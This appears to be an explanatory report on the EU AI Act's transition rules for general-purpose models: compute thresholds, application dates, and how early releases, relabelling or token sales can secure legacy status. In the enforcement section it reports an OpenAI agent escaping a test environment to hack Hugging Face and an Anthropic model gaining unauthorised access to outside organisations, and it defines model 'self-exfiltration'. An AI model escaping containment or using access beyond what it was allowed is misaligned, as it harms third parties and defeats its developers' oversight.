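# Grandfathering and release timing around the effective dates of AI compute thresholds

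## What compute thresholds and transition periods are

Some AI laws impose duties on a model's developer once training has used more than a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. When such a law takes effect, companies are often already selling models above the threshold. Legislators may give developers extra time to bring those models into compliance, or exempt the models permanently. Both are forms of grandfathering, which means applying lighter or later duties to whatever existed before a cut-off date.

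The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Among other things, it regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which companies build into chatbots, coding tools and search engines. The duties fall on the provider, meaning the person or body that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers of new models have had to comply since 2 August 2025. For legacy models, which were on the EU market before that day, providers have until 2 August 2027. Because two years is a long time in this industry, a company might be tempted to time or name its releases so that they count as legacy models.

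### Training compute as a legal trigger

A language model learns by processing text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, while a training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For many large language models a short formula comes close:

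training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to run a token through the model and about four to work out how each parameter should change.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it interprets this part of the Act, contain several worked examples. One model has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another has 600 million parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP therefore covers the second model but not the first, which has about six times as many parameters.

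Providers can also calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed the chips reached. The Commission accepts any method, provided that the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. If a provider's honest estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be above or below the 10^25 threshold.

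The Commission uses training compute for practical reasons, though legislators would presumably rather regulate what a model can do. It considers a precise list of the capabilities that make a model "general" unfeasible, whereas training compute combines the model's size and the amount of its data into one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. A company can also tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, because it reserves its chips before starting the large pre-training run, the main run that builds the model's general abilities. Capability tests can only be run once there is a model to test.

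Still, the European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy". The guidelines exclude a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP, for example, because it is not a general-purpose model. It is harder to fix the opposite error, where a capable model falls well under a threshold. This can happen when a developer uses a large model to teach a smaller one, a technique known as distillation, because the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small one's total.

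Three figures recur in the laws:

- **10^23 FLOP.** Above this, the Commission takes a model that can generate language, or images or video from text, to be a general-purpose model. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.
- **10^25 FLOP.** Above this, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is a systemic-risk model, one with the most advanced capabilities. The provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.
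- **10^26 FLOP.** California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use this figure to pick out the developers of "frontier" models, who may then owe duties such as reporting safety incidents.

The EU figures differ in legal weight. The Act sets the 10^25 FLOP figure, though a provider may argue that its model is an exception. The 10^23 figure is only an indicative criterion in guidelines that do not bind providers. Training a model of 100 billion parameters on roughly 17 trillion tokens would take about 10^25 FLOP.

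A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which it has the power to do, but it had not committed to doing so. For each model that crosses the threshold, the release date matters as well as the amount of compute.

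### Four dates that are easy to confuse

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have four dates, three of which fall on 2 August of successive years. The first comes from the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act. The European Commission's summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, lists the other three.

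| Date | Event | Effect for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | Entry into force | The Act is law, but providers have no duties yet |
| 2 August 2025 | Start of application | Duties begin for new models; this is also the cut-off date for legacy models |
| 2 August 2026 | Start of enforcement | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order recalls and impose fines |
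| 2 August 2027 | End of the transition period | Providers of legacy models must comply |

A statute becomes part of the law when it enters into force, but people have to obey its provisions only from their dates of application, and a long statute may have many such dates. The Act's general date of application is 2 August 2026, a year after the date for general-purpose models, and the gap is one source of confusion.

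Article 113 of the Act, which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, applies the chapter on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025 but delays Article 101, which covers fines, until 2 August 2026. A company that released a new model in September 2025 and ignored the rules was therefore breaking the law for eleven months while the Commission had no power to fine it. In its guidelines, the Commission said the duties still applied during this period, and it told providers already training systemic-risk models to notify it within two weeks of 2 August 2025. Fines can now reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

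The Digital Omnibus then moved several other deadlines in the Act but left the four in the table unchanged. Official summaries of the deadlines can be misleading. For 2 August 2027, the timeline chart in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists only a deadline for national "sandboxes" (supervised schemes for testing AI systems), although the transition period for legacy models ends on the same day.

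### What a law can do with older products

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* gives the current text of the Act's transition rules, and the options open to a legislator all appear there.

A permanent exemption leaves the old product outside the law. For example, a private company's hiring software that was on sale before the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems apply can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting them, as long as nobody significantly changes its design. This condition is a change clause, a rule that ends a product's grandfathered status once someone alters it enough.

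Delayed compliance gives an old product a transition period, after which the ordinary rules apply. For instance, providers of systems that generate text, images or sound must mark the output as artificial, but those whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start. The two extra years for legacy models are another example of delayed compliance.

When a rule applies immediately, it covers existing systems as well as new ones. The Act bans certain practices outright, and a system that scored citizens on their social behaviour, with the unfair consequences that the ban describes, became unlawful on 2 February 2025 however long it had been in use. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 179* page, gives the "unacceptable risk" of such uses as the reason for the early start.

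The effect of these forms also depends on the cut-off date. The exemption for high-risk systems used to cover those on the market before 2 August 2026. It now covers those on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, which the European Parliament and Council postponed to 2 December 2027 for hiring software and similar uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Companies therefore gained at least sixteen more months to release systems that qualify for an exemption with no end date. According to the amending law's preamble, once a single unit of a given type and model is lawfully on the market, later units of the same design have the same status. The cut-off for general-purpose models is a fixed calendar date, so postponing other parts of the Act does not change it.

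### Reasons for sparing what already exists

The usual argument for grandfathering is reliance. A company that lawfully developed and sold a product made its choices under the old rules, and its customers have since built their own work on the result. The Act's preamble makes this argument for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Recital 177* page lists the reasons as legal certainty, time to adapt and avoiding disruption, including for people who already use the systems. For general-purpose models, reliance is a much stronger argument for a model from 2023 than for one whose training began in early 2025, because the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024 and the later developer knew the rules were coming.

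A provider can write missing documentation or adopt a copyright policy after training an AI model, but it cannot easily remove a collection of books from the trained model. The sure way to do so is to retrain from scratch. Records of the training data may also be gone. The Commission therefore does not require providers of legacy models to retrain them where that is impossible or the burden would be disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

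A transition period also helps the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, because a small office can do more with new models if it does not have to examine every old one in the same month. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the office's evaluation unit at 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this supervision by 2030. Technical standards and national authorities were also not ready, which was the stated reason for postponing the high-risk rules, and the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research.

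A shortage of staff or standards can ease with time, so it justifies a delay but not a permanent exemption. Redoing old training will be no easier in 2027 than it was in 2025, so that difficulty supports a permanent exemption, but only from duties that reach back into the training data. It is no reason to postpone a risk assessment or better security.

The usual objection to grandfathering is that it favours incumbents and old products. A company that was selling its product before the cut-off date can keep selling it without paying to comply, while a newcomer with a similar product must pay from the first day. Sellers and buyers also have a reason to keep old products in use longer. If the products are risky, which is normally why the law exists, some of the riskiest may be the last to change.

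The European Commission has tried to ease the transition for newcomers by promising "particular consideration" to providers that had no systemic-risk model on the EU market before 2 August 2025. This promise concerns how the Commission will use its discretion and doesn't change the newcomers' legal deadline.

How much the objection matters depends on how quickly products age. A power station can run for decades, so an exemption for an old one is worth a great deal. AI developers replace their leading models far more often, sometimes within months, so an advantage tied to one model should fade as customers move to its successor, though it lasts longer if the successor is also exempt.

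### Releasing early and relabelling

Suppose that in July 2025 a company has a nearly finished general-purpose model called Heron. It had planned to test Heron for two more months and launch it in the EU in October, but it launches on 30 July instead. This makes Heron a legacy model, so the company's deadline for the documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary moves from October 2025 to 2 August 2027. Heron also launches with any problems that the two months of testing would have caught.

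In spring 2026 the same company finishes Osprey, a new model with its own large pre-training run. If it sells the model as Osprey, it must comply from the day of the launch. Instead, it calls the model "Heron 1.5" and claims Heron's deadline. This is relabelling, which means presenting a model that is new in substance as a version of an earlier one to keep the earlier one's legal status. If the claim holds, the company has until August 2027 to meet obligations that a competitor with a new model must meet at launch. If the claim fails, the company has been in breach since launch, and the Commission can fine it from 2 August 2026.

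## What the EU gives models released before August 2025

Heron's extra time comes from a single sentence in the AI Act, Article 111(3), under which the provider of a legacy model "shall take the necessary steps" to meet the Act's obligations by 2 August 2027. The sentence has no conditions. It applies regardless of the model's size or the company's reason for choosing its release date, and it has no clause about later changes like the one for high-risk systems.

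### Postponed duties or a duty to make progress

Lawyers could read the sentence in two ways. On the deferral reading, a provider has no obligations for a legacy model until 2 August 2027. On the progress reading, taking the necessary steps is itself a duty, so a provider that has done nothing by spring 2027 is already in breach, even though the deadline is months away.

The wording gives the progress reading some support. Legislators kept older high-risk systems outside the Act by writing that it "shall apply" to them "only if" their design changes significantly. They used no similar wording for legacy models, and "shall take" would be an odd phrase to choose if companies were allowed to wait.

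However, the same wording appears twice more in Article 111, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems for public authorities must take the necessary steps by 2 August 2030, and providers of older systems that generate text or images had until 2 December 2026 to take the necessary steps to mark their output. The Commission treats both rules as postponements. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page that its AI Office updates, it writes that the Act "will also apply" to the public-sector systems from a date in 2030. When it proposed the marking rule, it called it a "transition period".

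According to the same page, the Act "will apply from 2 August 2027" to legacy models, which "only need to be compliant" from then on. The page is not a careful legal text, since it gives 31 December 2030 as the date for public-sector systems, almost five months later than the date in the Act. But the Commission has also repeated the 2027 date for legacy models in several documents.

Law firms have mostly given their clients the same advice. Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that the duties began on 2 August 2025 only for models released on or after that day. A LexBlog post puts it slightly differently, saying that the rules become enforceable in August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones.

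The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that from 2 August 2026 it would enforce "all obligations" with fines, and it made no exception for legacy models in that sentence. A provider who read the sentence alone could be alarmed, but the Commission had quoted Article 111(3) in full a page earlier, so it presumably took the exception for granted.

The deferral reading is therefore the stronger one, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle it. The progress reading would also be hard to enforce. Article 111(3) has no milestones, so the Commission would have to show that a company was too far behind at some point before the deadline. The company could cite the Commission's website in its defence.

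Providers may behave similarly under either reading, because they must be fully compliant on 2 August 2027, and reconstructing how a team trained a model in 2023, perhaps after half the team has left, could take many months.

### The 2026 amendment and the date of the guidelines

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 111(3). The European Parliament and Council adopted the Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, lists eleven changes and notes that the legislators rolled back nothing that was already in force. In April 2026, the Commission's published answers gave 2 August 2027 as the expected date for the Act's "full roll-out". By August, the Commission had changed that date to 2 August 2028 to reflect the Omnibus, but it had not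 changed its answer about legacy models.

It is unlikely that the Commission also revised its guidelines on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026 in one place and to 28 April 2026 in another. The approved text is dated 18 July 2025, so the July date is probably a slip of one year. The source of the April date is less clear, but the firm's summary of the supposed new guidelines matches the 2025 text, down to the threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The Commission's own answers from 2026 also refer to the 2025 text by section number.

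### What providers can put off

Article 111(3) covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which for a general-purpose model means the following:

- **Technical documentation.** The provider must record how it built the model, keep the record up to date and give it to the AI Office on request.
- **Information for downstream companies.** Businesses that build products on the model must receive an account of its abilities and limits.
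- **A copyright policy.** The provider must have a way to identify and respect notices in which publishers reserve their rights.
- **A public summary of the training content.** Paul Weiss, another law firm, points out that a new model's provider must publish this at release, while providers of existing models have until 2 August 2027.
- **A representative in the EU**, if the provider is based elsewhere.
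- **The systemic-risk duties** described earlier, for the most advanced models. The tests must include adversarial testing, in which evaluators try to make the model misbehave, and the security measures must protect the computers that hold the model as well as the model itself.

If a model has a free and open-source licence and is not a systemic-risk model, its provider need not keep the technical documentation, inform downstream companies or appoint a representative. The provider of such a model released before August 2025 therefore gets only extra time for the copyright policy and the summary.

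The delay covers much more for a systemic-risk model, including the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission counts the theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, along with "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the company's control. If either happened to a legacy model in early 2027, the provider would not yet have to report it under this part of the Act. Many providers might report it anyway, because most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice.

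Copyright law and the Act's bans apply regardless of when a model was released, so a company that puts off writing a copyright policy still has to respect copyright. The Commission interprets only the AI Act in its guidelines.

### Notification of systemic-risk models

A provider must tell the Commission about a systemic-risk model within two weeks of the model crossing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. This takes far less work than testing a model or documenting its training data, and the AI Office needs to know which models exist before it can supervise them. These are practical reasons to expect providers to notify the Commission of legacy models straight away. The European Commission comes close to making this argument in its answers, where it calls notification one of the "straightforward" duties and expects providers to notify it "without any further delay".

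However, that answer is about duties that had already begun to apply, and Article 111(3) makes no exception for notification. The Commission was also more specific in its guidelines, where it set the deadline of two weeks after 2 August 2025 for providers that had trained, were training or planned to train a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market after 2 August ...". The request in the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines likewise concerns models "to be placed on the EU market". The Commission does not ask in either text for notification of a model that was already on the market.

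The more persuasive reading is that providers can delay notification along with their other obligations. The AI Office probably loses little if a company has since released a newer systemic-risk model, because the company had to notify the Commission of that one. It loses more if a company released one very large model in early 2025 and nothing since.

Since 2 August 2025, the Commission has been able to designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, and a panel of independent experts can alert it to candidates. But even if it designated a legacy model now, the provider would presumably still have until the 2027 deadline to meet the resulting duties.

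### Relief with no end date

The Commission's relief for providers that cannot redo past training does not expire in 2027. It exempts them from retraining and from "unlearning", which means altering a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Providers may also leave gaps in their account of the training data if the information no longer exists or recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must explain any shortfall in the copyright policy and the training summary.

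Suppose a developer copied millions of web pages in 2022 and ignored the publishers' notices reserving their rights. By August 2027 it needs a policy for respecting such notices, which it can follow when it next collects data, but it can't undo the 2022 copying. Under the guidelines it may keep the model on sale as it is, but it has to explain the problem, partly in a public document that the publishers' lawyers can read. If the publishers sue for infringement, the developer can't use the guidelines as a defence.

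The Commission's earlier working paper did not include this relief. It acknowledged that providers of legacy models would have difficulties and promised them the AI Office's cooperation. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, found the final version more explicit about what these providers must do and what they don't have to do.

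This relief has a weaker legal basis than the 2027 deadline, which is set in the Act. It rests on the Commission's interpretation, which the Commission may amend or withdraw and the Court of Justice may reject. The relief covers only training data and retraining, so the other duties apply in full from August 2027.

This also creates an awkward incentive, because a provider that lost its records or never kept them may publish a partial summary, while one that kept good records must publish a full one. The only check is that the provider must justify the gap, and the Commission has not explained what counts as a good justification or a disproportionate burden.

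### Two models released two days apart

Imagine two companies with almost identical models, both trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP on data they collected in 2023 and 2024. One company releases its model in the EU on Friday 1 August 2025 and the other on Sunday 3 August. (A model released on the Saturday would be in the same position as the Sunday model, since legacy models are those on the market *before* 2 August.)

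| Period | Friday model | Sunday model |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | No duties yet | All duties, but no fines |
| August 2026 to August 2027 | No duties yet | All duties, with fines |
| From 2 August 2027 | All duties, with fines; relief from retraining | All duties, with fines; no such relief |

In the first year, the Sunday company had to have its documentation, copyright policy and training summary ready at release, and to notify the Commission by 16 August 2025. The Commission could do little if the company fell short. The AI Office had even promised companies that signed the code of practice that, if they did not carry out every commitment immediately, it would assume good faith and help them catch up. During this period, the Friday company benefited mainly from avoiding the work of compliance.

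The gap between them widened on 2 August 2026, when the Sunday company became exposed to fines. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a start-up with a turnover of €100 million. In its guidelines, the Commission aimed these fines at providers "not fully compliant on that date", so the Sunday company may well escape punishment for anything it had put right by then. The Friday company cannot be fined until August 2027, so its advantage in exposure to fines lasts one year rather than two.

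From 2 August 2027 the two companies have the same duties, and the Friday company does not get a year without fines like the one the Sunday company had. It keeps its relief from retraining. Both companies collected their data in the same years and may have lost the same records, but the guidelines contain an express exemption only for the Friday company. The Sunday company can only tell the AI Office about its difficulties and hope it takes them into account.

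A provider has more reason to hope for leniency if this is its first systemic-risk model. The Commission promised newcomers "particular consideration", mainly so that they can release such a model on time. It asks them to contact the AI Office proactively and explain how and when they will comply. It also intends to allow for the shortage of experienced outside evaluators, which affects every provider that needs its model tested.

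A company that had only smaller models on the EU market before the cut-off date also counts as a newcomer. It can use the 2027 deadline for those models and still ask for special consideration when it releases its first large one. An established developer also gets the extra time for its old models, but no special consideration for new ones. The Commission has not specified what this consideration involves, so a newcomer cannot plan around it as it could around a fixed deadline.

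### How the AI Office has used its powers

The Sunday company's extra risk depends on how willing the AI Office is to act. Before August 2026, the office relied on technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff talk with providers about their practices. The European Commission said in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these dialogues would remain its "first tool of choice" and that it might use formal powers where dialogue was not enough. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, reported before the powers took effect that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

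The AI Office nevertheless moved to formal measures within about three weeks. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv in an interview for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the AI Office had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said these companies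 had not published the training summary or had not answered earlier informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue another, and can fine the company if it still does not answer.

Legacy status currently matters most for the copyright requests. A company can reply that it does not have to provide a training summary until 2027, but only if all its models were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Euractiv did not report how many of the companies met this condition, or whether the AI Office had checked release dates before writing to them.

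The security requests followed two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, states that the AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the incidents.

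None of these accounts mentions a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall. On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Act was "fully enforced" and warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission would not say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, so outsiders cannot tell which duties already apply to a given model.

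## Which event places a model before or after the date

The Friday and Sunday models differed only in their release dates. If the EU had sorted models by another event, such as the start of training, both might have fallen on the same side of the effective date. Developers can move some events more easily than others, and a regulator can check some dates from public information but others only from the developer's records.

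### Six events a law could use

A developer typically plans a large pre-training run and reserves chips for it, starts the run, passes the compute threshold partway through, finishes training, lets its own staff use the model, and then releases it. Legislators could tie the cut-off date to any of these steps.

| Event | Can the developer move it? | Can a regulator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the run | Easily, since a plan may be no more than a memo | Poorly, unless the law asks for firm evidence such as a contract for chips |
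| Starting the run | Somewhat; the chips and data must be ready, though a company could start early and pause | From computing logs and cloud companies' records |
| Crossing the threshold | A little, mainly through the way it counts compute | Only from the developer's own estimate |
| Finishing training | Easily, since the developer decides when to stop and can resume later | Poorly, because there may be no clear end |
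| First internal use | Easily, by giving a few employees access | Only from internal access records |
| First release | By weeks or months, once the model works | Easily for a public launch, less easily for a private sale |

It is hard to date when a training run crosses the threshold, though the crossing seems the natural choice for a law based on compute. Suppose a run uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days at a steady rate and passes 10^25 on day 30. With the permitted 30% margin of error, the true figure when the developer's count reaches 10^25 may be anywhere from 0.7 × 10^25, which the run reached on day 21, to 1.3 × 10^25, which it will reach on day 39. If the cut-off date fell within those 18 days, it would be open to argument whether the model crossed the threshold before or after it.

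The result also depends on which compute the developer counts. For systemic-risk models, the European Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training material that another model produced. If the developer generated 100 samples and kept ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute used in failed experiments does not. A developer that generated a lot of synthetic data beforehand therefore begins its training run with some compute already counted toward the threshold.

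The start of a large training run is harder to fake, because the run ties up a great many chips. But using it as the cut-off would protect far more models. If legacy status had depended on training having begun before 2 August 2025, a model started in July 2025 and released in spring 2026 would have qualified. The usual argument for grandfathering is weak for models still in training, because no customer relies on them yet. It does apply to some extent to the developer, who may already have chosen training data that it cannot later remove.

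Internal use can begin long before release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before the public could use it. A law that dated models by their first internal use would depend on records that only the company holds.

The AI Act uses more than one of these events. Notification depends on the threshold, the Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and legacy status depends on release.

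### What counts as a release in the EU

The Act's term for a release is "placing on the market," which Article 3(9) defines as "the first making available" of a model on the EU market. Under Article 3(10), making available means supplying the model "for distribution or use on the Union market" as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, so a company's free chatbot counts. Neither article requires a minimum number of users or a public announcement.

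Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, lists some of the ways to place a model on the market. A provider can offer it in a software library, as a download, as a physical copy or through an API, a connection that lets customers' programs send requests to a model on the provider's computers. The Commission's guidelines add cloud services, copying the model onto a customer's machines, chatbots on websites, mobile apps and some internal uses. The model is placed on the market when the provider first does any of these things. If a provider launches a chatbot in June and opens an API to the same model in September, the model has been on the market since June.

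*Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, an August 2025 note from the law firm Clifford Chance, calls the examples useful but insufficient, since the Commission still assesses each case individually. The examples are probably enough for most well-known models, because a public launch leaves announcements, price lists and press coverage from which the AI Office can usually establish the date without asking the company.

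### One product or many copies

The Commission wants companies to read its examples in line with the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product law. Slides by the Commission's industry department, DG GROW (2024), summarise the handbook's basic rule that making available "refers to each individual product" and that a company can place each one on the EU market only once.

The rule works well for physical goods. Suppose new safety requirements for kettles apply from March. If the manufacturer sold a kettle to a distributor in January, the distributor may still sell it to a customer in April, but a kettle of the same design that first leaves the manufacturer's warehouse in April must meet the new requirements. The lighter treatment ends by itself when the old stock runs out.

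An AI model has no stock to run out, because the developer can copy the parameters at almost no cost, and an API customer never receives a copy. If every download were an individual product, a model uploaded in 2023 would become a new product when somebody downloaded it on 3 August 2025, and the transition period would protect almost nothing. The Blue Guide's treatment of rentals does not help with downloads, but it fits an API better, because renting out the same item again does not place it on the market again.

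The Commission avoids the problem by treating the model, rather than each copy, as the product. For downloads, it gives the example of a model uploaded "for the first time", and it applies the 2027 deadline to a legacy model's whole lifecycle. This is the only workable reading of Article 111(3), and it resembles the Digital Omnibus's approach to high-risk systems. But it makes a single early supply very valuable, because one customer in July 2025 may be enough to give legacy status to every copy the provider supplies afterwards.

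### A preview for a few customers

Suppose Heron's developer gives three European companies access in July 2025 and holds the public launch until October. The small number of companies does not matter, since the Commission's example of copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure involves only one customer. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. The Blue Guide similarly excludes pre-production units that a manufacturer hands over for testing.

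How the three companies use Heron therefore matters more than how many there are. The preview is probably the first release if they use the model in their own business under an ordinary commercial contract, and probably isn't if they are looking for faults while the developer is still changing it. Many previews involve both uses, and the Commission has no rule for separating them.

Whether a developer wants its preview to count as a release also depends on the date. If the preview counted as a release before 2 August 2025, the developer gained legacy status. A developer running a preview today would rather call it testing, because a release brings immediate duties. A company whose terms of use described its July 2025 service as an experimental preview may struggle to argue later that it was a commercial launch.

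### A release abroad or inside another company's product

Only placement on the EU market counts. A model that launched in the United States in June 2025 and in the EU in September is a new model. The Blue Guide treats a website as an offer to EU customers only if the seller targets them, for example by accepting their payments and delivering to them. A developer that uploads a model to a public repository without excluding Europeans has presumably placed it on the EU market that day.

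When a model is built into another company's product, the date depends on where the developer supplies the model. If Heron's developer supplies it to a software company on the EU market in July 2025, that supply sets the date, even if the company's app does not appear until November. If the developer supplies it to an American software company outside the EU, the European Commission instead uses the day the customer's product containing Heron reaches the EU. Heron is then a legacy model if the app arrives in July, but a new model with immediate duties if it arrives in September.

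A developer that sells a model to a software company can avoid placing it on the EU market by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU. If the software company brings its product to the EU anyway, it becomes the model's provider. The law firm Weil's guide *Are you a GPAI model provider* advises American developers that want to stay outside the Act to write the exclusion into their contracts. The same clause would make it hard to claim later that the sale had placed the model on the EU market.

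These dates are harder for a regulator to verify than the date of a public launch. A supply agreement between two companies may be confidential, and the regulator may not be able to tell from the finished product which model it contains.

### A model used only in-house

Weil advises that the Act generally does not cover a model used only inside the company that trained it, provided that the model is not essential for a product or service and does not affect people's rights. Both conditions come from recital 97. A model that summarises staff meetings would normally not be covered. A general-purpose model that a bank trained and used to decide on loan applications probably would be, even though borrowers never use it directly.

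Pistillo argues for wider coverage. The main obstacle is that the Act treats systems and models differently. A system is one or more models combined with other parts, such as an interface and tools. The Act applies to a system once a company puts it into service, which can include using it internally, but to a general-purpose model only once a company places it on the market. On that basis, a company could use a model internally without having to meet any of the duties for models.

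Pistillo's most persuasive reply is that a company can do little with a model until it builds the model into a system. According to recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market. Pistillo adds that the opposite reading would be strange, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on specialised models but not those built on the most capable general ones.

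The reply does not remove Weil's two conditions, because the same recital states that the duties for models do not apply "in any case" to purely internal processes that meet them. The disagreement is therefore largely about what is essential for a product. A company might use an unreleased model to write code for its next commercial model and to help train it. The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether the unreleased model is then essential to the product or just a quicker way of making it. The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, but Pistillo reads this narrowly, so that a model that also helps the legal department would not qualify.

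The question became more pressing after the break-in at Hugging Face, in which an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role", according to OpenAI's technical report (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model they never released is outside the Act.

An interpretation that brings more in-house models under the Act would also have the unintended effect of letting more of them claim the 2027 deadline. Suppose the developer's staff in Dublin used Heron in an internal coding system from June 2025. If this placed Heron on the market, it became a legacy model in June, even though the public launch came in October. The AI Office would have to rely on the company's access logs to check such a claim.

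### A token release before the date

Suppose that on 30 July 2025 Heron's developer sells API access to one small firm in Vienna without announcing it, then launches the model publicly in October. Under the wording of the Act, Heron is probably a legacy model, because Article 111(3) requires only that the developer supplied it commercially on the EU market before the cut-off date.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) uses the word "avoision" for behaviour that may be technically permissible under the Act but has results that go against its intent. A token release fits that description. It also has fewer drawbacks for the developer than bringing forward the whole launch, since only one customer receives a model that may still need testing.

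The sale does have to be real. Under the Blue Guide, an agreement made before the product exists does not place it on the market, so taking orders in July for an unfinished model would not have been enough. A customer account that nobody could use would presumably not count either, because the developer would not have supplied anything for use. EU courts can also refuse a legal advantage to a company that artificially created the conditions for it. If the Vienna firm had no plausible use for Heron and paid a nominal price, the Commission could try that argument, but it might not succeed, since the developer could reply that it had met every condition in the text.

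The AI Office would first have to learn that the claim was based on the sale. It could then ask for the contract, the invoice and the server logs, and compare them. A careful developer would have these ready, so checking the date might be easier than proving that the release was a token one.

### Models in training on 2 August 2025

The European Commission wanted notice by 16 August 2025 of systemic-risk models, including those still in training or only planned. Holding such a model back until well after the cut-off date was therefore not supposed to delay its disclosure, and a model due out in late 2026 was covered in the same way as one due out in September 2025.

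Notification depends on compute, which providers can forecast. The Commission asks them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission at that point if the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

The short notice gives the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explains how the provider calculated it. It tells the AI Office that a model exists or is coming and roughly how large it is, but not necessarily what it can do. If the provider argues that its model does not pose systemic risk, it should add evidence about the model's capabilities, such as actual or forecast test results. The provider's other duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

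The rule is least clear for planned models, because the Commission did not explain how definite a plan had to be. A company that had reserved chips for a run in October 2025 was surely covered, while one with a vague ambition to train a larger model in 2027 probably was not. A duty to give early notice would make little sense if it began only at release, and according to the Act's preamble, providers are expected to know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. Even so, a developer might have objected that, under recital 97, the duties for models begin only when a provider places the model on the market.

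Some models could still stay off the Commission's list. The request did not cover models below 10^25 FLOP or models that a company intended never to release. Providers of legacy models can probably also wait until 2027, so a developer could have kept a very large model off the list by quietly selling access to one customer in July. Delaying the launch until the following year would not have kept it off.

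## When an updated model still counts as the old one

Developers often keep training a model after they release it. Suppose the developer of Heron, which launched on 30 July 2025, trains it for several more months in 2026 and sells the result to the same customers. If the updated Heron is legally still the old model, the developer still has until 2 August 2027 to comply. If it is a new model, the developer must comply from the day it releases the update.

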